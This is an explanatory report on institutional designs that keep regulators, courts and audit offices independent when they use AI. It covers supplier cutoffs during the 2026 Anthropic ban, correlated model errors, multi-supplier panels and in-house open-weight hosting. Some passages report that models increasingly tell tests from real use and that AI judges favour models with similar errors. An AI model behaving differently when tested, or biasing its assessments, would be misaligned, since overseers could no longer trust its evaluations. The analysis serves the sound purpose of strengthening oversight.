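# Institutional designs for keeping oversight bodies independent when they use AI

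## What independence means for an oversight body that uses AI

An oversight body is an institution whose job is to check others, such as a regulator, a court, a public audit office, an inspector general, a parliamentary committee or a news organisation. These bodies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to read documents, search evidence and draft text. Only a few companies make the most capable systems, and some of them are overseen by bodies that buy from them, so a regulator may end up using an AI company's product to check that company.

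Proposals for protecting the overseer's judgement range from buying AI from several suppliers to deciding some cases without AI. Comparing them requires a working definition of independence, and auditors and judges have spent decades writing down their own definitions.

### The standards of auditors and judges

Public audit offices examine how governments spend money. INTOSAI, their worldwide association, set out its standard in the *Declarations of Lima and Mexico*. Under the 1977 Lima declaration, an audit office can do its work properly only if it is independent of the body it audits and protected from outside influence. An AI supplier with no connection to the audit can still breach the second condition by influencing the office's work. A supplier that is also the audited body can breach both.

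INTOSAI treats independence as a matter of degree. Its Lima Declaration acknowledges that state institutions cannot be absolutely independent because they are part of the state, and asks that audit offices have as much independence as their task requires. The Mexico Declaration of 2007 sets out eight principles, including secure tenure for the head of the office, unrestricted access to information, freedom to decide the content and timing of reports, and control over the office's own resources. It also acknowledges that no audit office met all the detailed provisions.

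Judges have a similar code. In *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct 2002*, the Judicial Group on Strengthening Judicial Integrity required judges to decide free of outside influence, "direct or indirect, from any quarter or for any reason". Judges must also appear to a reasonable observer to be free of improper government influence. INTOSAI likewise wants audit staff to keep enough distance from the bodies they audit to "remain objective and appear objective".

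An oversight body is independent in fact if it is free of influence, and independent in appearance if an informed outsider can see that it is. A regulator that reviews a company using the company's own model might reach the right decision, but nobody outside could tell that it had. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief on how AI regulators acquire expertise, Von Knebel argues that even the perception of undue influence can damage a regulator's legitimacy and make other parties less willing to deal with it in good faith.

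These codes were written with people, money and access to files in mind. The Lima Declaration treats electronic data processing as something for auditors to learn and to audit, and nobody seems to have imagined it shaping the auditor's own conclusions. Under one principle of the Mexico Declaration, the executive should not control an audit office's access to the human, material and financial resources it needs, and its wording also covers tools.

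To be independent, an oversight body needs tools that let it reach and defend findings that neither the party it oversees nor the tools' supplier could have shaped or blocked. It must be able to defend a finding because the losing side will usually challenge it, and the body then has to explain how it reached that finding.

### Some terms

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text in response to a request, called a prompt. These patterns are stored in its weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for graded release of advanced models, describes as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour.

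Most people use a model through a hosted service, where the model runs on the supplier's computers and users send and receive text over a network. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run them, though the training data may stay secret. For a fully open model, the developer also publishes the training data and training code. An in-house model is one that an oversight body runs on computers it controls.

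A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail closed frontier models by six months to a year. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites this estimate, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) repeat it in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The taxonomy paper also lists what a host can do after releasing a model: update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor how people use the model, or shut the system down. The host loses these powers once the weights are public, which worries people concerned about criminal misuse. An oversight body has reason to worry about the host keeping them, since each one gives an outsider a way to monitor or interfere with its work.

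### A safety filing, step by step

Take an invented case. A developer wants to release a new frontier model and sends its regulator a 600-page safety filing with test results, descriptions of safeguards, a log of incidents and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Three officials have eight weeks to decide. They have a licence for a hosted language model, and they work like this:

1. They upload the filing and ask for a ten-page summary. Page 412 of the filing reports that a safeguard failed in 3 of 40 trials when users wrote in one particular language. The summary has it that safeguards "performed well across tests". Nobody opens page 412.
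2. They question the filing through the model. Which test supports this claim? What did the developer leave untested? The model also proposes questions for the officials to send back to the developer.
3. They ask for a draft decision with reasons. From here on they are editing a text that already leans one way.
4. An official signs. If the developer or a public-interest group appeals, the regulator has to show how it reached its view.

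The risk to independence depends on who supplies the AI. If the supplier is the developer under review, its own product is helping to judge its filing. If the supplier is a rival, it has a reason to want the filing to fail and should not see the contents. Even if the supplier has no stake in the outcome, its product determines what the officials read first.

The closest real parallel is Elsa, the AI assistant of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Chew and Yang (2026), two lawyers writing for drug companies, describe it as central to how the agency's scientific reviewers analyse submissions, find gaps in the data and set priorities. Until early 2026 Elsa ran on Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. Elsa proved vulnerable even though the FDA deals mostly with makers of drugs and medical products and, unlike the body in the invented case, does not review its AI supplier.

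### Five routes of dependence

A regulator that uses an AI tool can lose its independence in five ways. These need to be distinguished because a fix for one often does nothing for the others.

*An oversight body can lose access to its AI model.* On 27 February 2026, the US administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over AI safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The FDA's parent department told staff that they could no longer use Claude but could still use ChatGPT and Gemini, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting*. An FDA employee told NOTUS that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to use the model and that the ban would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". A court paused the order on 26 March, and the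 federal purchasing agency restored Anthropic's products (GSA, 2026). By then, Clinical Leader (2026) reported, Google's Gemini was already running in Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, and would soon be its main model. Having a substitute kept the reviewers working, but their tool changed quickly and with little public explanation.

The government cut that supply, against the supplier's wishes. A foreign government's actions can also affect supply. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on Khan. JusticeInfo (2026) recounts the prosecutor's move to a Swiss email provider. Microsoft denied ever suspending services to the court, and Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, treats the facts as contested. Christakis also points out that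 such suspensions are rare and have been narrow. The threat alone may weaken an oversight body's independence if officials start to wonder which findings could lead to the loss of their tools.

*The output can be tilted.* The missing page 412 is an example, and it can happen without anyone intending it. A supplier makes thousands of choices about training data, what counts as a good summary, and which subjects the model should refuse to discuss. A safety filing about dangerous capabilities is full of such subjects. A model may also favour the company that made it. In the UN report *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Satterthwaite (2025) warns that private companies may influence judges through the design and training of their tools, and that a summary which plays down some of the evidence may lead a judge to disregard it. Using AI to write drafts adds the risk of automation bias,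 the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Satterthwaite relays UNESCO's concern that judges may begin to explain why they departed from the machine's answer instead of giving reasons for their own. Testing a model for tilt before buying it is of limited help because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models have become better at telling a test from real use.

*The supplier can see what the overseer is working on.* The officials' prompts in step two show what they suspect. If the supplier is also the developer, it could learn which sections worry the regulator weeks before any formal question arrives, and prepare. Contracts and separate hosting can reduce this risk. Elsa, for example, ran in a tightly controlled, government-approved cloud. But someone other than the regulator still operates the machines. Satterthwaite warns courts that companies may seek to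 make money from the data they extract, or charge courts an ongoing licence fee for access to their own records.

*A regulator's AI tools can miss the same flaws as the developer's.* Suppose a developer checks its filing with a language model that misses one flaw in ten, and the regulator's check also misses one in ten. If the misses are unrelated, one flaw in a hundred gets past both. If both sides use the same model and it fails on the same flaws, one in ten gets past, and the regulator's check catches nothing the developer's missed. Models from different companies can have a milder form of this problem if they tend to make mistakes on the same cases (correlated errors). This can happen without anyone intending it or breaching a contract.

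*Staff can lose the ability to work without AI.* Officials who have not read a long filing unaided for three years may no longer be able to. Satterthwaite fears this for legal research, drafting and even judicial reasoning, and sees a larger danger that a court will come to think in the patterns of its tools and stop producing the kind of judgement it exists to produce. Loss of skill also makes the other routes worse. An outage would only delay a regulator whose staff can still read the 600-page filing, but without that skill the regulator would have to approve the filing on trust or miss the deadline.

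### Capture, and how this differs from it

An older worry is regulatory capture, which Von Knebel defines as the process by which special interests shape state interventions to serve private rather than public goals. Von Knebel distinguishes three forms. Materialist capture works through money and jobs, such as campaign donations or the prospect of a post in industry. Cultural capture works through loyalty and status, as when regulators come to see the industry as their own side. In information capture, firms overwhelm the regulator with complex material or hand over only the evidence that suits them. One of Von Knebel's examples is Boeing, which, before the 737 MAX disasters, lobbied for the right to certify its own work. Courts face their own version of capture. *Justice is not for sale*, an earlier UN report by Satterthwaite, describes companies and wealthy individuals who try to influence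 who becomes a judge and lobby sitting judges.

These forms of capture all require someone who wants the job, admires the executive or believes the briefing. Dependence on tools can undermine oversight without any such person. The three officials could be incorruptible, and rather hostile to the developer, and still lose access to their model on a Friday evening or never see page 412. The standard remedies don't address this dependence, since a waiting period before officials may join the industry does not correct a bad summary. The two problems overlap in information capture, because a model supplied by the overseen firm is one more channel through which that firm controls what the regulator knows.

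### The case that AI makes overseers more independent

The same literature also offers a serious argument that AI can strengthen an oversight body's independence. Von Knebel finds that understaffed regulators rely more on the firms they regulate, and that being able to evaluate claims independently preserves their bargaining power. Three officials working without AI, with eight weeks to review a filing, would probably read the developer's executive summary and sample the rest. With a language model, they can ask which test supports each claim in the filing and check claims they once had to accept.

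Some of the evidence on using AI for oversight is favorable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, a draft report for the US government's advisory body on administrative procedure, Karanicolas (2024) describes a trial at the Environmental Protection Agency in which using AI to target inspections improved detection of waste-law violations by 47%. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes a Danish tool that searches the web for dangerous products in 16 European countries, work that people used to do by hand. Brazil's courts have more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and Satterthwaite, who is not enthusiastic about AI, reports that many people there think a tool to speed up cases is worth the risk.

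These successes, however, come from a different kind of tool. The Environmental Protection Agency's compliance office built its system with the University of Chicago rather than renting a general-purpose model from a company it inspects. The system produced a list of places to visit, so inspectors could check its results on site. To check a summary of a safety filing, someone has to reread the filing. If officials must repeat the tool's work in order to trust it, as Satterthwaite observes of judges, the tool saves them no time.

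Still, the argument is right to compare an overseer that uses AI with the same overseer facing the same 600 pages without it. The overseer without AI was never very independent of the developer's account, so accepting some dependence on a supplier may well be worth it. How much dependence, and what kind, will vary with the design.

Two questions therefore apply to every design. Can a real institution run it with its actual budget, staff, purchasing rules and deadlines? Which of the five routes does it close? For instance, a contract term that forbids the supplier to read the regulator's prompts costs little and narrows one route, provided that somebody can check compliance, but it leaves the other four unchanged.

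## Buying AI from several suppliers

An oversight body that depends on one company's AI can lose it overnight, as the FDA's reviewers found in February 2026. The obvious remedy is to buy from more than one company. A body can keep a second company's AI as a spare or use AIs from several companies together as a panel, and the two approaches protect against different risks.

An oversight body can use one company's model for daily work and hold a contract for another's as a spare, so that staff can switch if the main one becomes unavailable. For the spare to work when it is needed, the body must get security approval for it in advance, keep prompts and document links working on both models, and rerun its tests whenever either supplier changes its model. Much of this effort goes into maintaining a product that staff do not normally use.

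With a panel, officials put the same question to several models, accept the answer if the models agree, and send disagreements to a person. In the invented safety filing example, the summary left out the failed safeguard on page 412. The officials would do better to ask yes-or-no questions about the filing, such as whether it reports any test in which a safeguard failed. Comparing three summaries would not help much, because summaries of 600 pages always differ. If two models answer no and the third answers yes and points to page 412, an official opens page 412. A simple majority vote would have given the wrong answer, so the referral to a person matters more than the vote.

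### USAi, a shared platform

The US government runs a platform that can support both arrangements. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, launched USAi in August 2025 so that federal agencies could try AI models at no cost. It opened with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

FedTech's *Tech Trends 2026* (2025) describes a service with three parts. Staff use a single chat window to reach all the models. An agency's own software can also send requests directly to the models for jobs such as processing large batches of documents. A console lets the agency control who uses which model and compare the models on standard tests or its own. By December 2025, more than 20 agencies had joined.

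GSA decides which models go on the platform. GovCIO Media & Research's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce* reports that GSA officials described the role as "curator of sorts", with a primary focus on American models. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said in FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025) that agencies on a shared service lack "complete autonomy with what models you want to use", and that a niche need, such as a specific adversarial model, might not reach the top of GSA's list. This limitation matters for an AI regulator because it has many niche needs.

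Whitman also expected USAi to be a short-term product that the market would replace, but it has lasted so far. Will (2026) reported in September, in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, that GSA now charges agencies a platform fee plus the cost of what they use. By late October, GSA was moving from small pilots to broader operational use, according to Bracken (2026) in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*. GSA says it does the "boring" work of buying and testing, and saves each agency months of security approval. Sharing that work is probably the only way a small oversight body can afford several suppliers. But then part of the executive chooses the suppliers, which is awkward for a body that oversees the executive.

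Usage charges also affect the design, since a panel of three pays for every question three times. The research firm Gartner warns that pricing by consumption makes costs hard to predict, because vendors are not open about how they count and bill usage (cited in Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

### What a panel of three can catch

Suppose a regulator turns a filing into 1,000 yes-or-no questions and puts them to three models. Each model gets 10% of them wrong, and the errors are independent, so a mistake by one model doesn't change the chance that the others make it too. The chance that all three are wrong on a question is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%. A majority vote is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single model. If the regulator instead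 refers every disagreement to a person who always decides correctly, the error rate falls to 0.1%, or one question in 1,000.

Now suppose that on 60% of the questions the three models are always right or wrong together, and that their errors are independent on the other 40%. The majority is then wrong on 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2.8% of questions, about 7.1%. All three are wrong on 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0.1%, about 6.0%.

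| | Independent errors | 60% of questions behave as if there were one model |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is wrong | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| All three are wrong together | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| Models disagree, so a person looks | 27% | 10.8% |
| Share of any one model's errors that disagreement reveals | 99% | 40% |

In the overlapping case, all three models agree on about 60 wrong answers in 1,000, and officials see nothing to distinguish these from correct answers. This could be worse than using one model, since an official who would have checked a single answer may accept three matching ones without checking.

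As the third row of the table shows, a panel with independent errors is expensive to run because people have to settle 270 of every 1,000 questions. When errors overlap, that number drops to 108. A manager who sees fewer referrals might conclude that the models have improved, when they have only started making the same mistakes.

### How alike the mistakes are

Separately built systems can fail on the same inputs, a problem software engineers encountered long before language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently, using 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from one specification.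 On a million test inputs, individual programs rarely failed, but several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among the 71 models on Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third if the models had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Among the 349 models on the public leaderboard of the AI company Hugging Face, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

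The 60% on Helm and the 60% in the arithmetic above are different quantities. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The arithmetic assumes a share of questions on which the models always succeed or fail together. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so Kim and colleagues' figure would be 100% even if the models' errors were independent. Still, the leaderboards show that models' mistakes have a common pattern, which makes it hard to believe that their errors are independent.

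Buying from different companies reduces shared errors less than a buyer would hope. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on the Helm leaderboard, and about 7 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even across companies and designs. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

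A third test by Kim and colleagues is closer to reading a safety filing than multiple-choice questions are. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human rating had a correlation of about 0.65, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match. The true correlation between the models' errors is probably lower, because an odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. They also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer picked a language model at random to do the ranking, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak, but the result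 still suggests that a fourth or fifth supplier adds much less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend by another method. Its measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, because two accurate models will often agree when both are right. A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Across 130 models, comparing only those from different developers, the score rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, whereas Knight and Leveson's result is usually explained by some inputs being difficult for everyone.

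The researchers also tested what happens when one model marks another's work, which is roughly what a regulator does when it uses AI to check a filing that a developer drafted with AI. Nine models judged the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for the marked models' actual accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Meta model as 67% correct, although the Meta model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. A regulator therefore has reason to avoid both the model the developer used and its close relatives.

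Both studies used models that are now outdated, and neither tested them on the long documents that regulators read. If the trend has continued, today's models make even more similar mistakes. But they also make fewer mistakes, and an overseer cares about how many errors get past every model. Three identical models that are wrong 2% of the time would let through fewer errors than the overlapping panel in the table.

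A regulator can measure the overlap on its own cases instead of relying on leaderboard figures. Suppose it has several hundred old questions with known answers, and two models that each get 90% right. If their errors were independent, both would be right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions. Suppose the regulator instead finds 92.8%. An older measure that Goel and colleagues built on divides the excess agreement by the maximum possible excess, which gives (0.928 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.6. This is the 60% overlap in the table. USAi's console would suit this exercise because it offers custom tests. The regulator could then choose a second model whose errors overlap less with the first's, even if it scores slightly lower.

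### The break with Anthropic

The US government's order to stop using Anthropic's products was also an unplanned test of how quickly public bodies can change supplier. In the contract dispute behind the order, Anthropic prohibited the use of its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Defense Department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. PBS reported that the president told most agencies to stop immediately and gave the Pentagon six months. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 3 March the defence secretary formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, which let the department bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for the department.

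FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reports how several agencies had been using Claude and what they did next. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) details the State Department's switch away from Claude.

| Agency | Use of Claude | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | StateChat, an internal chatbot with thousands of users | Moved to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in early March |
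| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | Moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini within days |
| Health and Human Services | Department-wide access | Disabled Claude at once and told its divisions to plan for alternatives |
| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries, drafting and decision support, in an early trial | Stopped soon after the announcement |
| International Trade Administration | Automated reports and data graphics, planned | Stopped |
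| NASA | Two chatbots, one in a pilot and one planned | Said it would meet a six-month deadline; no clear replacement |
| Defense Department | Intelligence analysis, coding and classified work | Stopped by early October |

The federal housing agency also ended all its use of Anthropic's products, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026).

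Agencies that used Claude as a chatbot or coding assistant replaced it in days if they had an approved alternative. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that migration had "proceeded easily", though a department carrying out a presidential order has little reason to report trouble. StateChat already ran on several models, and a source with direct knowledge of it said the ban had proved that approach right. But the new model's training data ended in May 2024, while the old one's ran to June 2025, Nextgov/FCW reported. Officials could therefore no longer rely on the model's training for questions about laws passed between those dates.

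The ban also revealed how little agencies knew about which models they depended on. FedScoop checked the published AI inventories of 20 agencies and found Claude or Anthropic in about half of them, which is almost certainly an undercount. Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, despite the 100 engineers. The Department of Veterans Affairs got Claude through another company's security product, which accessed the model through Amazon's cloud. An oversight body could buy from two vendors and later find that both products run on the same model, so it has to ask each vendor which model its product uses.

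The Pentagon's switch from Claude took more than seven months. Until shortly before the dispute, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026), which quotes an official alarmed at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". A source close to Palantir, a defence software company, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that changing the model itself was "simple". But users told Capacity that replacing Claude throughout their work could take up to 18 months, mainly because they would have to rebuild connections to other systems and revalidate those systems. A contractor told Air Force Times (2026) that xAI's Grok, a possible substitute, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. One official said staff had gone back to querying large datasets by hand in tools such as Excel,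 according to Fine Day Radio.

Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials in September expected to have all classified work off Claude by October. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, later than its end-of-August target, according to a Korean news story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). In the invented case, a switch like the State Department's would take up a week or two of the officials' eight weeks, but one like the Pentagon's would last longer than the whole review.

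Courts have ruled for both sides. In August a federal judge in California found that the government's actions were unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling permanently blocked the wider ban but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon, 2–1, on a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and Morse thought on 20 November that the full court would probably grant one (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

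The appeals court's two-judge majority accepted that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing certain tasks (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court did not find that this had happened, but the majority considered the risk of a supplier secretly influencing a model's behaviour real enough to justify excluding the supplier. An oversight body that buys AI to check others has at least as much reason to worry about that risk.

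Meanwhile, civilian agencies have gone back to buying from Anthropic. On 27 October GSA announced a new deal that gives federal agencies 40% off Claude's usage prices with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson. Semafor reported that in April, weeks after dropping Anthropic, Treasury was already seeking access to the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses that the model was said to be able to exploit. A backup model can take over drafting and coding, but it cannot replace a capability that only one supplier has.

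### Which dependence several suppliers remove

For everyday work, a tested spare protects an oversight body from being cut off from AI, but only if the two products run on different models and no single party can withdraw both. USAi met the first condition but may not meet the second. GSA removed Anthropic from the platform on the day of the order. Agencies kept the other suppliers' models, but an order against all the suppliers would have cut off every agency on the platform just as fast.

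Tilt is harder to address. A panel can expose a slant that belongs to one supplier, because the other models don't share it. If one of a regulator's three suppliers is the company being overseen, the regulator can leave that company's model off the case and still compare the other two. But comparing models would not reveal a slant common to the whole industry. For instance, every large developer has reason to make its models cautious about dangerous capabilities, and three vague answers about the same test would look like agreement. Using several suppliers reduces shared blind spots only to the extent that their models make different errors, and evidence from Kim, Goel and their colleagues suggests that the errors differ less than one would expect from separate companies.

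With a panel, more suppliers could learn what the regulator suspects, because every question the officials ask goes to three companies. Some of them may be rivals of the developer under review. An idle spare doesn't add to this risk because it receives no questions.

Staff who settle disagreements between the models get regular practice on contested questions, but they never see the questions on which all the models agree, which is where the shared mistakes are. To find those mistakes, someone has to sample the unanimous answers and work through the filing behind each one without looking at the models' answers.

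## Running open-weight models in-house

When an oversight body runs an open-weight model in-house instead of using a panel of hosted ones, no supplier sees its questions, and the developer can't change or withdraw the model. But the body has to do the work a supplier normally does, and it still relies on a model that somebody else trained.

### From download to daily use

Suppose the regulator in the invented safety filing case wants its own model running before the next filing arrives. It would go roughly like this:

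1. *Choose a model.* The regulator rules out models made by the developer whose filing it expects. It then reads the licences, because some developers restrict what people may do with their weights. In Epoch AI's data on model releases, Google's Gemma 4 carries such restrictions, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, does not.
2. *Verify the download.* The developer publishes a fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents. The regulator computes the code again from its own copy. If anyone has altered the file on the way, the codes will differ. They will match, however, if the developer itself put something harmful in the file.
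3. *Test the model on past cases.* Officials take several hundred closed cases with known answers and see how many the model gets right. Unpublished cases are best, since the model may have learned the published ones in training.
4. *Host it.* The model runs on the regulator's own servers, so confidential filings stay inside the building and no supplier learns which sections worry the officials.
5. *Fix the version.* The regulator stores the weights, the software that runs them, the settings and the standing instructions. Nobody can then change the model silently between one filing and the next.
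6. *Restrict the network.* The server gets no connection to the internet. If the model or its software misbehaves, it has nowhere to send the files.
7. *Log use.* The system keeps every prompt and answer, along with a model version record, which identifies exactly which model, settings and inputs produced an output. If the developer appeals, the regulator can rerun the summary that its officials read. The logs also show what officials suspected, so few people should have access to them.
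8. *Decide when to upgrade.* Officials run the old and new models side by side on the past cases, and switch between filings rather than halfway through one. They keep the old weights for as long as anyone can still challenge a decision made with them.

A model can pass the fingerprint check and still run badly because of a wrong setting. The US government's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), guarded against this when it tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI ran the model on chips it rented and reproduced the developer's published score on a set of science questions before trusting its other results. A regulator could run the same check in an afternoon or two.

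Reproducing a model's output exactly can be difficult. Language models choose words partly at random, so the regulator has to switch the randomness off or record it. On a busy server, the chips may also add numbers in a slightly different order from one run to the next, which occasionally changes a word. A regulator that expects an appeal can reduce this risk by processing the filing on a machine that is doing nothing else.

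Other oversight bodies would value different steps. A newsroom that hosts its own model keeps a confidential source's documents away from a technology company it may be investigating. A court would probably care most about keeping the model version fixed, since a party may ask what the software showed the judge.

### Audit offices and competition authorities

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, built its own system, Galileo, and released it internally in 2023. Beth Killoran, GAO's chief information officer, told the news site MeriTalk that the office could not rely on the products others use because "we have accounting standards and audit standards". GAO feeds Galileo its past audit reports and checks whether the answers match those its staff would give, much like the third step above. FedScoop reported that early in the project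 Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, told a House subcommittee that the office wanted to search its reports in a more sophisticated way and later share the tool with Congress.

Killoran did not say which model Galileo uses, so it may not be open-weight. GAO was also moving all its systems to the cloud and consolidating dozens of custom-built applications onto three commercial platforms, two of them Microsoft's. An office can therefore design its own AI system and still run it on a supplier's machines. The supplier can shut those machines down, although it cannot easily bias the system.

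Competition authorities have a reason to want their own AI tools, since they investigate the technology companies that sell AI. In *Generative AI Use by Competition Authorities* (2026), May, a competition expert at the OECD, reports that several authorities have built AI tools inside their own systems to stop data from leaving. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority is developing its capability largely in-house, and Canada's Competition Bureau has a generative AI platform, COMPASS, that processes large volumes of documents. May favours starting in-house and growing step by step, partly because staff who run a model come to understand the technology they investigate. Some outside products began as tools for private competition lawyers, who often oppose the authorities.

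May warns that if an authority provides no AI tool, its staff might use unapproved ones, including tools controlled or influenced by firms involved in antitrust proceedings. An official who pastes a case file into a public chatbot bypasses every protection listed above. Providing a decent in-house model is probably the best way to remove the temptation to do so.

### What it costs

The weights are usually free, but running them costs money, mainly because of the memory they need. If the regulator picks a model with a trillion parameters, as some of the strongest have, the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, holds 141 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them holds 1,128. That leaves little room for the documents the model is processing, but storing each parameter in half a byte frees 500 gigabytes, usually with a small loss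 of accuracy.

In this example, a regulator has 300 officials who use the model daily. It buys two such servers so that one can take over if the other fails and staff can test new models without stopping work. Two engineers keep the system running, one specialist handles security and another tests models on past cases. The prices in the table are round assumptions, not supplier quotes.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
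|---|---|---|
| Two servers | $400,000 each, replaced after four years | $200,000 |
| Maintenance | 10% of the purchase price | $80,000 |
| Electricity | 28 kilowatts with cooling, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $37,000 |
| Four staff | $200,000 each, including overheads | $800,000 |
| Total | | $1,117,000 |

That is about $3,700 per official per year, and more than 70% of it is salaries.

A hosted version of a similar model would be far cheaper. Suppliers charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. If each official makes 20 requests a day on 230 working days, and each request uses 20,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the regulator uses 27.6 billion input tokens and 1.4 billion output tokens a year. At the prices NIST lists for DeepSeek V4 Pro, $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, this would cost about $53,000. A careful regulator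 would still need perhaps two of the four specialists to test the hosted model and look after security, so it pays about $660,000 a year more for the control it gets by running a model in-house.

The regulator could also rent the 16 chips in a government-approved cloud. At $4 per chip per hour, for 12 hours each working day, they would cost about $177,000 a year, compared with $317,000 for owning, maintaining and powering the servers. The cloud company could then end the regulator's access, but the regulator would keep its copy of the weights and could move them elsewhere.

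May doubts that small authorities can hire the necessary people, and notes that many authorities can't match private salaries or don't want to upset their own pay scales. If only one engineer understands an in-house system, the authority depends on that engineer. Authorities could develop a system jointly, an option May raises, or choose a smaller model. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters and fits on a single H200 at half a byte per parameter. It is weaker than GPT-5, the closed model OpenAI released two days later in August 2025. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, gpt-oss-120b has about 141 points and GPT-5 has 150.

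### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. A regulator that cannot use Chinese models, for legal or political reasons, would therefore be about six months behind closed models instead of about three.

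Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January 2026. Other reports have quoted a longer lag from Epoch, of six months to a year, while another Epoch estimate is slightly shorter, at three months and 7 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete, with closed models handling tasks about 1.7 times as long. Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

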